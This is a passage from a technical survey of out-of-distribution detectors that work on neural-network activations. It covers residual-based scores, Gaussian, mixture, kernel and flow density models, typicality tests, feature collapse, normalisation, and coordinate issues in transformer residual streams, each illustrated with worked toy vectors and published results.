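For B's neurons with D = 1, the main direction runs along the correlation. B's residual is 1.41, clearly larger than the 0.22 typical of a familiar vector. The vector (10, 10) is ten standard deviations from the mean, but its residual is 0 because it lies in the main direction. A's 100 neurons vary equally in every direction, so the choice of main directions is arbitrary. With D = 50, A's squared residual would typically be about half of its squared length, or 200, compared with 50 for a familiar vector. C lies at the origin in this example, so its residual is 0.

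The residual also does not depend on which class an input resembles, so the full method, called virtual-logit matching (ViM), combines it with the logits $z_k$. It multiplies the residual by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra class:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,\text{Residual}(v)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha\,\text{Residual}(v)}}.$$

The constant is the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average residual, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. For example, if the logits are 4, 1 and 0 and the extra logit is 4, the score is 0.48. If the residual doubles, the extra logit rises to 8 and the score to 0.98. If the residual halves instead, the extra logit falls to 2 and the score to 0.11. The method requires no retraining, and the extra computation is about as much as for the output layer.

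On the BiT network, the residual alone had an AUROC of 97.7% for photographs of textures but 76.8% for the plants and animals in iNaturalist. The average residual was 8.2 for the textures and 4.7 for iNaturalist, the lowest average of the four novel collections. Adding the logits raised the AUROC to 98.9% for the textures and 89.3% for iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method gains less when novel images have small residuals.

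The logits do not reliably reveal novel inputs that the residual misses. For example, a vector such as (10, 10) can arise when a familiar input's activations grow by a constant factor. The largest logit then grows too, as in the theorem about overconfident ReLU networks, so the score falls and the input looks even more familiar. The Mahalanobis distance would flag this vector, whose squared distance is 103.

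Autoencoders have a similar weakness, because they can reproduce a novel input well if it lies near the surface they have learned, even if it is far from any training data. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) tested a remedy, adding the Mahalanobis distance within the compressed representation to the reconstruction error. Each autoencoder learned one MNIST digit, and the other nine were novel. In the main comparison, FPR95 improved for eight of the ten digits, for example from 72% to 41% for the digit 3, but for the digit 5 it rose from 27% to 66%.

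## Density-based detectors

A density-based detector warns when a new activation vector has a low estimated density (probability per unit of volume). With many neurons, densities become extremely large or small, so detectors use the negative logarithm of the density as the score. The models in the table differ in which shapes they can represent and how much data they need. The table assumes one class, d neurons, n training vectors, and a detector that warns only about low densities.

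| Density model | Numbers stored | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per neuron, log-densities added | 2d | warns | accepts | accepts |
| One Gaussian with full covariance | d² + d | warns | warns | accepts |
| Mixture of m full Gaussians | m(d² + d + 1) | warns | warns | accepts |
| Kernel density estimate | nd | warns | warns | accepts |
| Normalising flow | weights of a second network | warns if well fitted | warns if well fitted | accepts |

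### One Gaussian per neuron

The simplest model fits a normal distribution, or Gaussian, to each neuron and treats the neurons as independent. The log-density of a vector is then a sum over neurons:

$$\log p(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left[ \frac{(v_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \ln\big(\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}\big) \right].$$

With 100 independent neurons, familiar vectors have an average log-density of about −142, with a standard deviation of 7. Vector A has a log-density of −292, which is 21 standard deviations lower. Vector B has a log-density of −2.84 on its two neurons, which equals the average for familiar vectors because the model does not include the correlation between them. A neuron that is zero on every training input has a standard deviation of zero, so the designer has to leave it out or set a minimum standard deviation.

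*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) builds a monitor on such Gaussians. The monitor counts the neurons whose values lie within two standard deviations of the mean for the predicted class, instead of adding up the log-densities, and warns when the count is too low. This amounts to counting exceedances of bounds at roughly the 2% and 98% quantiles.

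A sits exactly on these bounds, so a monitor using the true means and standard deviations would accept it. If the bounds were estimated from 10,000 training vectors, about half of the bounds would fall just below 2.0. A would then have about 50 neurons within bounds, compared with 95 for a familiar vector, and the monitor would warn. But a vector with 1.9 on every neuron would have all its neurons within bounds, although its squared length is 361.

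Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiments of Henzinger and colleagues with the same four image collections and network designs. In each experiment they adjusted the threshold until both monitors had similar false-alarm rates, measured as a share of all warnings rather than of familiar inputs, then compared how many novelties each one detected. The Gaussian monitor detected about as many as the boxes or more in most settings, and clearly more on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on MNIST, it detected 80.0% of novelties with four layers, and 9.8% of its warnings were false. Hashemi and colleagues still call the occasional low detection rates and high false-alarm rates a problem for industrial use.

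They found the result surprising because their monitor ignores correlations, whereas boxes are multidimensional. But a single box also ignores correlations, and multiple boxes capture them only as far as clustering helps. The advantage more likely comes from tighter bounds and tolerating a few deviations, as in RangeAD.

There is little evidence that activations are normally distributed. Hashemi and colleagues plotted twelve neurons, some of which matched a bell curve well and others less well. A count depends less on this assumption than a summed density does, because the bounds only have to contain most of the familiar values.

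Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, later combined this approach with the box monitor.

### A full Gaussian for each class

A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix Σ includes the correlations:

$$\log p(v) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D^2(v) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| - \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

Here D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the determinant |Σ| grows with the volume the class spreads over. The model flags B, where the density is about 300 million times lower than at (1, 1). If all classes share one covariance matrix, the last two terms are constant, so ranking inputs by their density under the nearest class is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance.

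When each class has its own covariance matrix, the determinant affects which vectors a common density threshold accepts. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 on each of 100 independent neurons and another has a standard deviation of 3. Typical vectors of the wide class then have a log-density about 110 lower than typical vectors of the narrow class. A common threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar vectors is low enough to accept squared distances of up to about 340 from the narrow class's mean, although 95% of that class is within 124. Setting a threshold for each class avoids this.

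Separate matrices also need more storage (about 2.6 million numbers for ten classes and 512 neurons, ten times as many as one shared matrix) and far more data. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc criticise estimating such densities from too few observations. One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues suggested fitting joint Gaussians to small groups of neurons. This needs less data but catches B only if both its neurons are in the same group.

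*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class's activations in a late layer, weights each Gaussian by the frequency of its class, and adds up the densities. It also constrains the network during training so that different inputs keep different activations. Without this constraint, a novel input's activations could fall among those of familiar inputs, where no density model would detect it.

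### Mixtures

Adding up class densities gives a mixture of Gaussians with one component per class. A mixture can also have several components within a class:

$$p(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j),$$

where the weights $\pi_j$ add up to 1. The usual fitting procedure resembles k-means, except that each vector can belong partly to several components.

A single Gaussian fitted to the class with half its vectors near (0.1, 0.1) and half near (0.9, 0.9) has its highest density at (0.5, 0.5), between the groups. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, a mixture of two Gaussians, one per group, has a density there about 4.4 million times lower than at either group's centre.

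The designer must choose the number of mixture components, and each component needs enough data to estimate its own covariance matrix. A component can also shrink onto a single training vector. The density there then grows without limit and makes the fit appear ever better, so the fitting procedure needs a minimum variance. Hashemi and colleagues note that a mixture can in principle approximate any distribution to any precision, but this doesn't establish how many training vectors are needed.

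### Kernel density estimates and surprise adequacy

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on every training vector and averages the bumps:

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(v - v_i).$$

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The method assumes no overall shape, but it must store all the training vectors and compute n distances for each check. On B's neurons, with 10,000 training vectors and a bandwidth of 0.2, the estimate at B is on average about 40,000 times lower than at (1, 1).

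*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) uses this estimate to choose which inputs to test a network on. Its likelihood-based surprise adequacy is the negative log of the kernel density of the activation vector, taken from one selected layer to limit computation. This extends earlier work that used kernel densities to detect adversarial examples.

A distance-based version of the score divides the distance from the input's activation vector to the nearest training vector of the predicted class by the distance from that training vector to the nearest training vector of any other class. According to *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), earlier studies found that the distance-based version did better at choosing test inputs, selecting data to label and predicting the network's mistakes. None of these tasks is novelty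 detection, but the result is consistent with how kernel estimates behave in large layers.

### Why kernel estimates need so much data

A kernel estimate is reliable only where several training vectors lie within about one bandwidth. The next table shows how many training vectors it takes for an average of ten to lie within 0.5 of the mean, when the neurons are independent with standard deviation 1. Getting ten within 0.5 of any other point takes more training vectors, because the density is highest at the mean.

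| Neurons | Training vectors needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 85 |
| 5 | about 6,600 |
| 10 | about 44 million |
| 20 | about 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | about 5 × 10¹¹⁰ |

Two vectors can differ on each extra neuron, so the share of vectors that are close on all neurons shrinks by a growing factor. Widening the bumps lets each one reach more vectors, but it also smooths out the density, which hides narrow gaps such as the one B falls into.

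With too few vectors, the nearest one determines almost the entire estimate. Suppose the two nearest training vectors are at squared distances of 120 and 125, which is plausible with 100 neurons. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the nearer one contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times, as much as the other. The score is then roughly

$$-\log p(v) \approx \frac{\lVert v - v_{(1)} \rVert^2}{2h^2} + \text{constant},$$

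which ranks inputs by their distance to the nearest neighbour. This still catches A, but the detector is no longer measuring density in any useful sense. Real activations may vary in fewer directions than the layer has neurons, which would reduce the numbers in the table. Even ten effective directions would be too many for most training sets.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a neural network f that turns each activation vector into a vector z of the same length. Its layers are all invertible, and training adjusts them so that familiar vectors come out with independent standard normal coordinates. The density then follows from how much f stretches space around v:

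$$\log p(v) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(v);\, 0, I) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\right|.$$

A common building block keeps half the coordinates and shifts and scales the other half by amounts that it computes from the first half. Another block then changes the coordinates that the previous one kept. One block is enough for B's neurons:

$$z_1 = v_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{v_2 - 0.95\,v_1}{0.312}.$$

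B becomes (1, −6.2), whose squared length is 40, the same as B's squared Mahalanobis distance. A flow made only of fixed shifts and scalings like this one is a full Gaussian. If neural networks compute the shifts and scales, the flow can also follow curved clouds. But the designer then has to train and run a second network, and its density is not guaranteed to be accurate far from the training data, where the detector needs it.

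### The densest point is not a typical one

A detector that flags only low densities misses C with any of these models. C lies at the mean of the 100-neuron example, where the density is highest. Its log-density of −92 is 50 above the average for familiar vectors, so the density at C is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher than at an ordinary vector. Yet no ordinary vector lies near C, because the region around the mean has almost no volume. A ball of radius 1 around the mean has 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 10, which far outweighs the higher density.

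Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether an input belongs to the typical set. This is the set of vectors whose negative log-density is close to its average H over familiar data:

$$\big| -\log p(v) - H \big| \le \varepsilon.$$

For independent standard normal neurons, the left side is half the difference between the squared length and d, so the typical set is a shell with a radius of about √d, which is 10 here. The next table uses a full Gaussian for B.

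| Vector | Negative log-density | Difference from H | Limit for 95% of familiar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 292 | 150 | 14 |
| B | 20.7 | 19 | 2 |
| C | 92 | 50 | 14 |

The test catches all three. It would still accept the mean of B's two neurons, where the difference is only 1. This is correct because familiar vectors occur there.

But a vector's length doesn't show how its values are spread across neurons. A vector with 10 on one neuron and 0 on the other 99 has a squared length of 100, so the test rates it as perfectly typical, although a min–max box would reject it.

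### High likelihoods for foreign images

A year earlier, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had found a similar failure in density models of images. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on the pixels of one image collection and measured the density it assigned to images from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher densities.

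| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of about 1.07 bits per value means that the density of a house-number image was typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a familiar image. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

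Their explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel. Under a Gaussian model of the familiar data, novel data with the same mean but a 10% smaller standard deviation have a log-density that is higher by an average of 0.095 per coordinate, or 292 over 3,072 independent coordinates. Moving all pixels closer to medium grey also raised the likelihood, as expected. The analysis is approximate and covers only a restricted kind of flow, but the same pattern appeared in the unrestricted models.

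The typicality test fixed some of these cases. Nalisnick and colleagues applied it in 2019 to batches of images, averaging the log-densities within each batch. The next table shows the share of novel batches that the test detected with Glow while rejecting at most 2% of familiar batches.

| Trained on | Novel images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
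| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A monitor that judges each input on its own would have even less information than a test on batches of two. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the test detected only about 20% of batches of 150. With a different model trained on Fashion-MNIST, it detected 1% of batches of letters at every batch size, because the letters and the clothes had almost the same likelihoods. No one-sided or two-sided threshold on the likelihood can separate such data.

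### From pixels to activations

These experiments modelled pixels, so they do not show that density models of activations fail in the same way. The pixel models seemed to capture low-level statistics such as contrast and smoothness, which a classifier's late layers partly discard. A late layer also has far fewer coordinates than an image, and training has grouped its activations by class. Pixel models assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but the Mahalanobis detector, a Gaussian density model of activations, caught 54.5% of house numbers on a CIFAR-10 network without tuning.

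A milder form of the problem occurs in activations. Some novel images produce short activation vectors, as the previous section described, and these vectors lie closer to the centre, where the estimated density is higher.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem goes deeper than poor models. Their starting point is that an invertible change of coordinates preserves all the information about an input, so it should not change whether the input counts as an anomaly. But it does change densities. In one dimension,

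$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose a neuron's value has a standard normal distribution and then passes through an exponential function, and the monitor can read it before or after the function. Before the function, the density is 0.054 at −2 and 0.242 at 1, so −2 is the more unusual value. The function maps these values to 0.14 and 2.72, where the densities are 0.399 and 0.089, so the value that started as 1 is now the more unusual one. If the monitor replaces each value with its quantile, the distribution becomes uniform and every value has the same density.

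Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give every point any chosen density. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a familiar point and a novel point without changing the overall distribution. Both results hold even for a perfect density model, and they also affect the typicality test because it uses only the density.

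In a monitor, the layer is fixed, and nobody scrambles its coordinates to defeat the detector. Many ordinary coordinate changes also preserve the ranking of inputs by density. For example, in a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights doubles the neuron's activations but leaves every prediction the same. This halves the density everywhere, so the ranking does not change. No invertible linear change of coordinates affects the ranking by a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. Such a change can affect the ranking by a kernel estimate with a fixed bandwidth, because the kernels do not stretch with the data.

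A nonlinear change of coordinates, such as reading a layer after a curved activation function instead of before it, can still change how inputs rank by density. Two networks could therefore make identical predictions while their layers ranked the same inputs differently. The theorem implies that a better density estimate may not make a better detector, though it doesn't show that density detectors fail on real layers. Whether low density indicates novelty depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce, and only tests on novel inputs can show whether it does.

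Le Lan and Dinh recommend scoring the ratio of two densities, one for familiar data and one for a background that includes the expected anomalies. The stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels, so the ratio does not depend on the coordinates. The relative Mahalanobis distance is close to such a ratio, with all the training data as the background. The cancellation holds for the true densities, but not for Gaussians refitted after a nonlinear change of coordinates. The designer also has to guess what the anomalies will look like, which the original density methods were meant to avoid.

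### Recent comparisons

Mahalanobis++ (2025) improved the Gaussian model by normalising the activation vectors. One could also try a more flexible density model, such as a flow.

In *VMEM-φ*, Rana, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) compared a flow with simpler methods. They monitored a spiking neural network, whose neurons build up an internal voltage and fire when it crosses a threshold. The network finds cars and pedestrians in recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel. They fitted the detectors to clean recordings and tested them on six simulated sensor faults. The table shows AUROC on single frames at the highest fault severity.

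| Detector | Average over six faults | Faulty bright pixels | Missing image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own combined score | 80.9% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Normalising flow | 62.4% | 97.4% | 46.4% |
| Gaussian (Mahalanobis) | 60.3% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.2% | 93.0% | 49.9% |

The flow beat the Gaussian by only two points on average, and both were slightly worse than chance at detecting missing regions. Much of the combined score's lead comes from extra measurements of where in the image the activity occurs. When Rana and colleagues removed these measurements and averaged the scores over 64 frames, AUROC for missing regions fell from 98.7% to 47.8%.

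Their score also includes a two-sided Mahalanobis distance, which flags unusually small distances as well as large ones, so it could catch C. Removing this distance from the combined score hardly changed the results, so there is little sign that small distances mattered here. The test covers sensor faults, not unfamiliar objects. Rana and colleagues also adapted the competing methods to the spiking network themselves.

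## How the choice of layer and coordinates decides what can be seen

The detectors described so far work only on activation vectors, so they can use only the differences between inputs that the monitored layer preserves. Suppose the layer after B's two neurons outputs only their sum. B, at (1, −1), then becomes 0, the average value for familiar inputs. B was unusual because of the difference between its two neurons' values, and no shape, distance or density fitted to the later layer can recover that difference.

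### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps novel inputs to the same activations as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. Ordinary training squeezed the whole plane onto a single line of activations, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. The collapse did not hurt classification, because position along the line was enough to tell the two classes apart.

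The same thing happens with images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it with dogs as the novel class. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

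Li and colleagues wanted to find out how much of such failures comes from the activations and how much from the detector. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images, which no real detector could do, and repeated this for four ImageNet networks. On the harder novel collections, even this classifier could not clearly separate the two groups. But a linear classifier also could not separate vectors like C from a shell of familiar vectors around them, even though their lengths are very different. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible.

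Even when the activations contain the necessary information, the detector may not use it well. Keeping only the number of principal components that worked best for each novel collection improved the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But components chosen for one collection made detection worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like cannot make this choice reliably.

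### Training data from a single domain

Collapse can also hide inputs that look nothing like the training data. If every training image is a medical scan, the features that distinguish scans from other pictures do not help to classify the scans. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network trained this way loses all information about the domain if it keeps only what it needs to predict the class labels. Real networks do not compress this thoroughly, so the theorem shows a tendency but does not establish what any particular network has lost.

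They tested the idea on 11 single-domain collections, such as satellite photographs, tissue samples and pictures of food. In each one, they held out a third of the classes as novelties from the same domain. They also used novelties from other domains, including digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. The table shows the average FPR95 for ten of the collections. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network trained on a wide variety of pictures.

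| Activations and detector | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then ResNet, nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

On the food pictures, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 62.7% of images from other domains when it used the classifier's activations and 0.6% when it used DINOv2's. But DINOv2 was worse at detecting new classes within a domain, because it had not learned the fine distinctions between the known classes. The last row shows a method that combines the two networks. A nearest-neighbour filter on DINOv2's activations rejects images from other domains, and a second detector checks the rest using the classifier's activations.

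The filter requires running a second network, and it works poorly when the training set contains outliers. For example, the eleventh collection, which was of rocks, included a picture of a marble countertop. Outliers like this pushed the filter's threshold so high that the combination still missed 52.5% of images from other domains.

A detector can miss many inputs from other domains even when the network has kept the information needed to detect them. On the tissue samples, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 31.6% of images from other domains, while the Mahalanobis distance missed only 3.8% with the same network. The network had therefore kept much of the domain information, but the nearest-neighbour detector made poor use of it. Yang and colleagues likewise say that their tests only put a lower bound on how much domain information remains.

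### Training against collapse

The usual remedy is the training constraint mentioned earlier for *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Known as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, it limits how much the network f can shrink or stretch distances:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2).$$

Here $d_I$ is a distance between inputs and $d_F$ is a distance between activation vectors. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the activations.

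Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways to impose the constraint. A penalty during training can discourage gradients that are too small or too large, but the method is sensitive to the penalty's weight in the objective. Reversible layers can guarantee the constraint but need much more memory. They chose to combine residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

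A layer with a residual connection outputs x + g(x). If g changes by at most half as much as its input, two inputs at distance 1 have outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 apart, so the outputs cannot coincide. The guarantee weakens with depth, because ten such layers in a row could shrink the distance to 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth.

Spectral normalisation was tested on two models that place a Gaussian process on a network's activations. A Gaussian process becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data, so it relies on the network to map novel inputs far from that data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, AUROC was 49.8% without the constraint and 95.9% with it for one model, and 87.6% and 95.8% for the other. But the unconstrained models also used an older type of network without residual connections, so the gain is not due to spectral normalisation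 alone.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) credits most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. Also training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. The study found that preserving more information can do harm, since a network forced to keep colour information while it learned ordinary MNIST digits performed worse on coloured digits.

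The constraint also depends on how the designer measures distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes measuring this distance as difficult for high-dimensional data. For example, moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most pixel values without changing what it shows. A constraint based on pixel differences would require the network to keep the two versions' activations far apart.

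Training that pulls each class's activations together may make detection worse. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without CenterLoss, a term that draws activations towards their class centres. CenterLoss improved classification but lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. The difference is small, and the detector was trained on 5,000 house-number images and then tested partly on other house numbers. Still, the result contrasts with that of Kueffner and colleagues, whose box monitor usually became more accurate after they retrained the network to form tighter clusters.

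A designer can check for collapse without real novelties to test on. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) suggests withholding part of the training data, retraining the network on the rest, and checking whether the withheld inputs get activations distinct from those of the other inputs. This tests only the withheld kind of input, so other novelties could still collapse.

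### Earlier layers and channel summaries

A monitor can also read earlier layers, before the network has discarded as much information. But convolutional layers have far too many values for a box, and the values move when an object moves in the image. BBAS, Yahiaoui and colleagues' scored version of the box monitor, therefore reduces each channel to three numbers, computed before the ReLU function: the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions where the value is positive.

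For example, a channel with the values −1.0, 0.5, 2.0 and −0.5 at four positions has a minimum of −1.0, a maximum of 2.0 and a positive share of 50%. Rearranging the values leaves all three numbers unchanged. The summaries are therefore robust to movement, but they also can't reveal that an image's familiar parts are in the wrong places, unless a later layer responds to the arrangement.

The next table shows AUROC for the exceedance count as they added more convolutional layers to the last hidden layer.

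| Layers monitored | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Plus one convolutional layer | 92.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| Plus two | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Plus three | 95.2% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| Plus four | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the extra layers raised far-OOD AUROC by more than six points and lowered near-OOD AUROC by more than three. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which differ between photographs and house numbers but much less between two collections of similar photographs. Monitoring these layers therefore adds little information about near-OOD images but adds random exceedances to the count. Each 512-channel layer contributes 1,536 summary values, three times the number of neurons in the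 last hidden layer, so the added layers can easily dominate an unweighted count.

The choice of summary has a similar trade-off. With two convolutional layers, the positive share alone gave the best far-OOD result on CIFAR-10 (95.8%) but the worst near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 (72.1%). Using all the features together was a compromise, at 94.5% and 77.5%. Yahiaoui and colleagues made two convolutional layers the default for the CIFAR tests, but a designer who cannot predict the novelties can't tell from the table which setting is best.

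BBAS clusters the training images by their positive shares only, but draws the boxes around those clusters using all the features. This avoids clustering very long vectors, a problem that had led Henzinger and colleagues to build a separate monitor for each layer. Clustering by other features changed AUROC by at most 1.4 points in any of the four tests.

### Dividing by the length

Many detectors divide each activation vector by its length before comparing it with others. This removes differences in scale between images and between classes, which is how Mahalanobis++ improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. BBAS normalises the channel minima, the channel maxima and the last hidden layer separately, but not the positive shares.

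Normalising each vector to length 1 removes everything that made A unusual. A's length is 20, so each of its values drops from 2.0 to 0.1. The values in normalised familiar vectors range from about -0.37 to 0.37, and every direction is equally common among these vectors because the neurons are independent with equal variance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is now about 100 for A and for every familiar vector. A box, a nearest-neighbour detector and a density model would not flag A either.

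B keeps an unusual direction, but it stands out less. About 2% of familiar vectors point within 10 degrees of B's direction or its opposite, because vectors near the mean can point anywhere. Before normalising, a deviation like B's had a one-in-four-billion chance of occurring. C is all zeros, so it has no direction. BBAS adds a tiny constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves C at 0 and inside the box. If C had tiny random values instead, normalising would turn it into an ordinary vector.

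Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that a normalised monitor is less sensitive to changes that appear mainly in magnitude. Such changes can indicate novelty. Sun and colleagues normalised because their nearest-neighbour detector scored the short vectors of novel images as familiar, but a different detector could have flagged those images because their vectors were short.

A 2025 detector by Liu and Qin, which Ray describes, does use the vector's length, together with how close the vector is to the output layer's weight vectors. In the single-domain tests by Yang and colleagues, the detector missed 36.1% of images from other domains with the fine-tuned ResNet, compared with 25.8% for nearest neighbours. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show how useful the length is by itself.

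A monitor could normalise the vectors and check their original length separately. Lower and upper limits on length form the shell described earlier, which rejects both A and C. In real networks the shell would often be wider and less useful, as in the SwinV2 transformer that Müller and Hein examined.

### Axes in transformers

A box depends on the directions of its axes, and in transformers these directions can be partly arbitrary. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Each block of layers computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream.

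Suppose the residual stream represents some property of the text as a value of 3 on one coordinate and 0 on another. If these two axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the same property would have a value of about 2.1 on both. If the designer also rotated the weights that read from and write to the stream to match, the network would produce the same outputs. Normalisation steps complicate this, but the designer can usually absorb their scaling into the weights. Two networks could therefore behave identically while box monitors on their residual streams flagged different inputs.

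Rotating the axes does not change the Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix, but it does change a version that uses only each coordinate's variance. Individual coordinates may still be meaningful in practice, because common training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight separately, which can favour some axes over others.

Inside a block, by contrast, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change its outputs. Hinkamp and colleagues monitored both these neurons and the block outputs in the Swin V2 image transformer. With bounds at the 1% and 99% quantiles and both kinds of novel image combined, their exceedance count had an AUROC of 97.1% inside the blocks and 93.6% on the block outputs. Almost all of the difference came from the space photographs (96.3% against 90.9%). However, they monitored four times as many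 values inside the blocks, so the choice of axes may not be the reason for the higher AUROC.

Boxes on the residual stream can still work. Yahiaoui and colleagues drew theirs around the output of the last block in two ImageNet transformers. The plain exceedance count had near-OOD AUROCs of 82.0% and 81.3%.

### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values hundreds of times larger than the rest, sometimes only at particular tokens. This causes more difficulty for some detectors than for others.

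Suppose a stream has 4,096 independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for 71% of the average squared distance from the mean, so a ball or a nearest-neighbour detector mostly measures that one coordinate. A box or an exceedance count is less affected by it, because each coordinate has its own interval. Rotating the box at random would spread the large coordinate's variation over all the axes and raise their typical standard deviation from 1 to about 1.9, which would hide small deviations.

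The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the large spread, although variances that differ by a factor of 10,000 make the covariance matrix harder to invert accurately.

A coordinate that is only occasionally large causes more trouble. Suppose its standard deviation is normally 1, but it takes the value 1,000 in one of every 1,000 training vectors. Its overall standard deviation is then about 32. A new value of 20 should stand out, but it adds only about 0.4 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, instead of the 400 it would add without the rare large values. A min–max box would also accept it, since the interval reaches 1,000. Bounds at the 1% and 99% quantiles would hardly move, so a count of coordinates outside their bounds would still include this one.

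A full covariance matrix over 4,096 coordinates also needs a lot of data. With 5,000 training prompts and normally distributed coordinates, the average squared distance of vectors from new prompts of a familiar kind would be more than five times that of the training vectors. The designer needs more data, fewer coordinates or a simpler covariance matrix.

### Detectors on language models

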